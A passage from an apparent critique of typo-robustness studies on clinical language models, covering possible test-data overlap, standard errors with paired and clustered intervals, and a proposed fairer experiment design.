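The tasks also use different kinds of text. The entity task uses published abstracts, and the other three use hospital notes. All three models had extra pretraining on notes from MIMIC-III, the source of MedNLI's premises, so their pretraining data may have included some of the test premises, though not the labels.

Models might handle typing errors better in familiar text, but nobody has tested this on these datasets. The source of the text can affect scores noticeably even without added errors. When Hu, Zuo and colleagues moved their models from one group of clinics' notes to notes from other hospitals, relation extraction scores fell by 19 points.

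Placeholders could also have kept the errors out of the marked terms in the relation task. Moradi and colleagues probably started from the BLUE release, whose own models used such placeholders. Their relation test set has 6,293 items and their training and development sets total 3,121, the same numbers as in BLUE. But the printed electroencephalogram example has misspellings inside the marked terms, so the models received the words themselves, unless the examples came from a separate version of the data.

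### Sampling error

Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because another set of test items would give slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For an accuracy p measured on n independent items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Each hand-checked test has 200 items. At that size, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from about 74% to 86%. On MedNLI's full test set of 1,422 pairs, the standard error at the same accuracy is about one point. For a correlation of 0.84 on the 412 similarity pairs, the standard error is about 0.015, using a standard approximation.

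These figures may overstate the uncertainty in the losses. A robustness test usually runs the same items with and without an edit, and items that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference for each item, then the standard error of those differences.

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 items right. After an edit, it gets 16 of those wrong and 4 others right, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate tests, the six-point loss has a standard error of 4.2 points, which is too large to rule out chance. A paired calculation accounts for the 180 items whose results stayed the same, and gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the loss is then about 2 to 10 points, which excludes zero.

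The four hand-checked edits don't fully benefit from pairing because the clean scores come from the whole test sets. A paired calculation for the other twelve would need the models' answers to each item, not just the published averages.

Pairing also doesn't help much in comparing one task with another when each task has its own items, because the difference between the two losses includes the uncertainty in both. With letter-level changes, ClinicalBERT lost 6.3 points on inference and 6.1 on entity recognition, and these losses are too close to rank.

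Related items add to the uncertainty. MedNLI has three hypotheses for each premise, so its 1,422 test pairs come from 474 premises, and one damaged premise can lead to three wrong answers. Sentences from the same abstract or hospital note are related too. Miller shows how to correct for this by treating each group of related items as a cluster. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

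*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which is variation in a model's answers to the same questions, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. (This is not the Wang who built MedSTS.) The repeated fine-tuning runs by Moradi and colleagues measure only prediction noise.

Prediction noise matters more for prompted models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Wang gives the example of a test with 164 programming problems, of which a model solves about half. Two models' scores would need to differ by 11 points for a significant result, or by 8 points if the analysis compared the models problem by problem. Averaging several answers to each problem, in addition to this pairing, would reduce the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

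### A fairer experiment

A fairer comparison would use the same sentences for all four tasks. Doctors could mark the entities and relations in hospital notes that the models weren't trained on, write hypotheses for some of the sentences, and pair those same sentences with others for similarity ratings. Each task could then be tested with the same error in the same sentence, such as a misspelled "pneumonia".

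The program would misspell a fixed share of the words, perhaps 5%, 10% and 20%, and record where each error fell. For the inference and similarity pairs, it would alter only the shared sentence. The experiment would test the key-word explanation directly by reporting separate results for errors inside the marked terms, in the words that express the relation, and everywhere else. Running a letter-based model beside one that uses word pieces would show how much of each task's loss comes from the tokenizer.

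To test the explanation about labels and ratings, one could score the same similarity ratings twice, once as numbers and once rounded to whole labels from 0 to 5. If the type of output matters, the loss should differ between the two scores even though the model and sentences are the same. The inference model's probabilities would also help, since they would show how much an error affected the model even when its answer stayed the same.

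Two doctors who had not seen the original answers would then answer the edited items for each task. Items they couldn't understand would be excluded, and the remaining edits would be classified as label-preserving or label-changing based on the doctors' answers.

Edits that preserve the correct answer need a separate score from edits that change it. For the first group, the score would be the loss in accuracy, F1 or correlation, together with the share of answers that stayed the same. For the second, it would be the share of items on which the model gave the new correct answer or, for similarity, how closely the change in its rating matched the change in the doctors' ratings. An average over both groups could make a model that ignores every edit look fairly good.

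Each loss would need a paired confidence interval that clusters sentences from the same note, and each score would need a simple baseline showing what a system could get without doing the task. The test would also have to be much larger than the hand-checked sets of 2021. If about 10% of answers changed between right and wrong, as in the example above, two tasks scored by accuracy would each need about 1,850 independent items to distinguish a two-point difference between their losses from chance. With 200 items each, the difference would have to be about six points.
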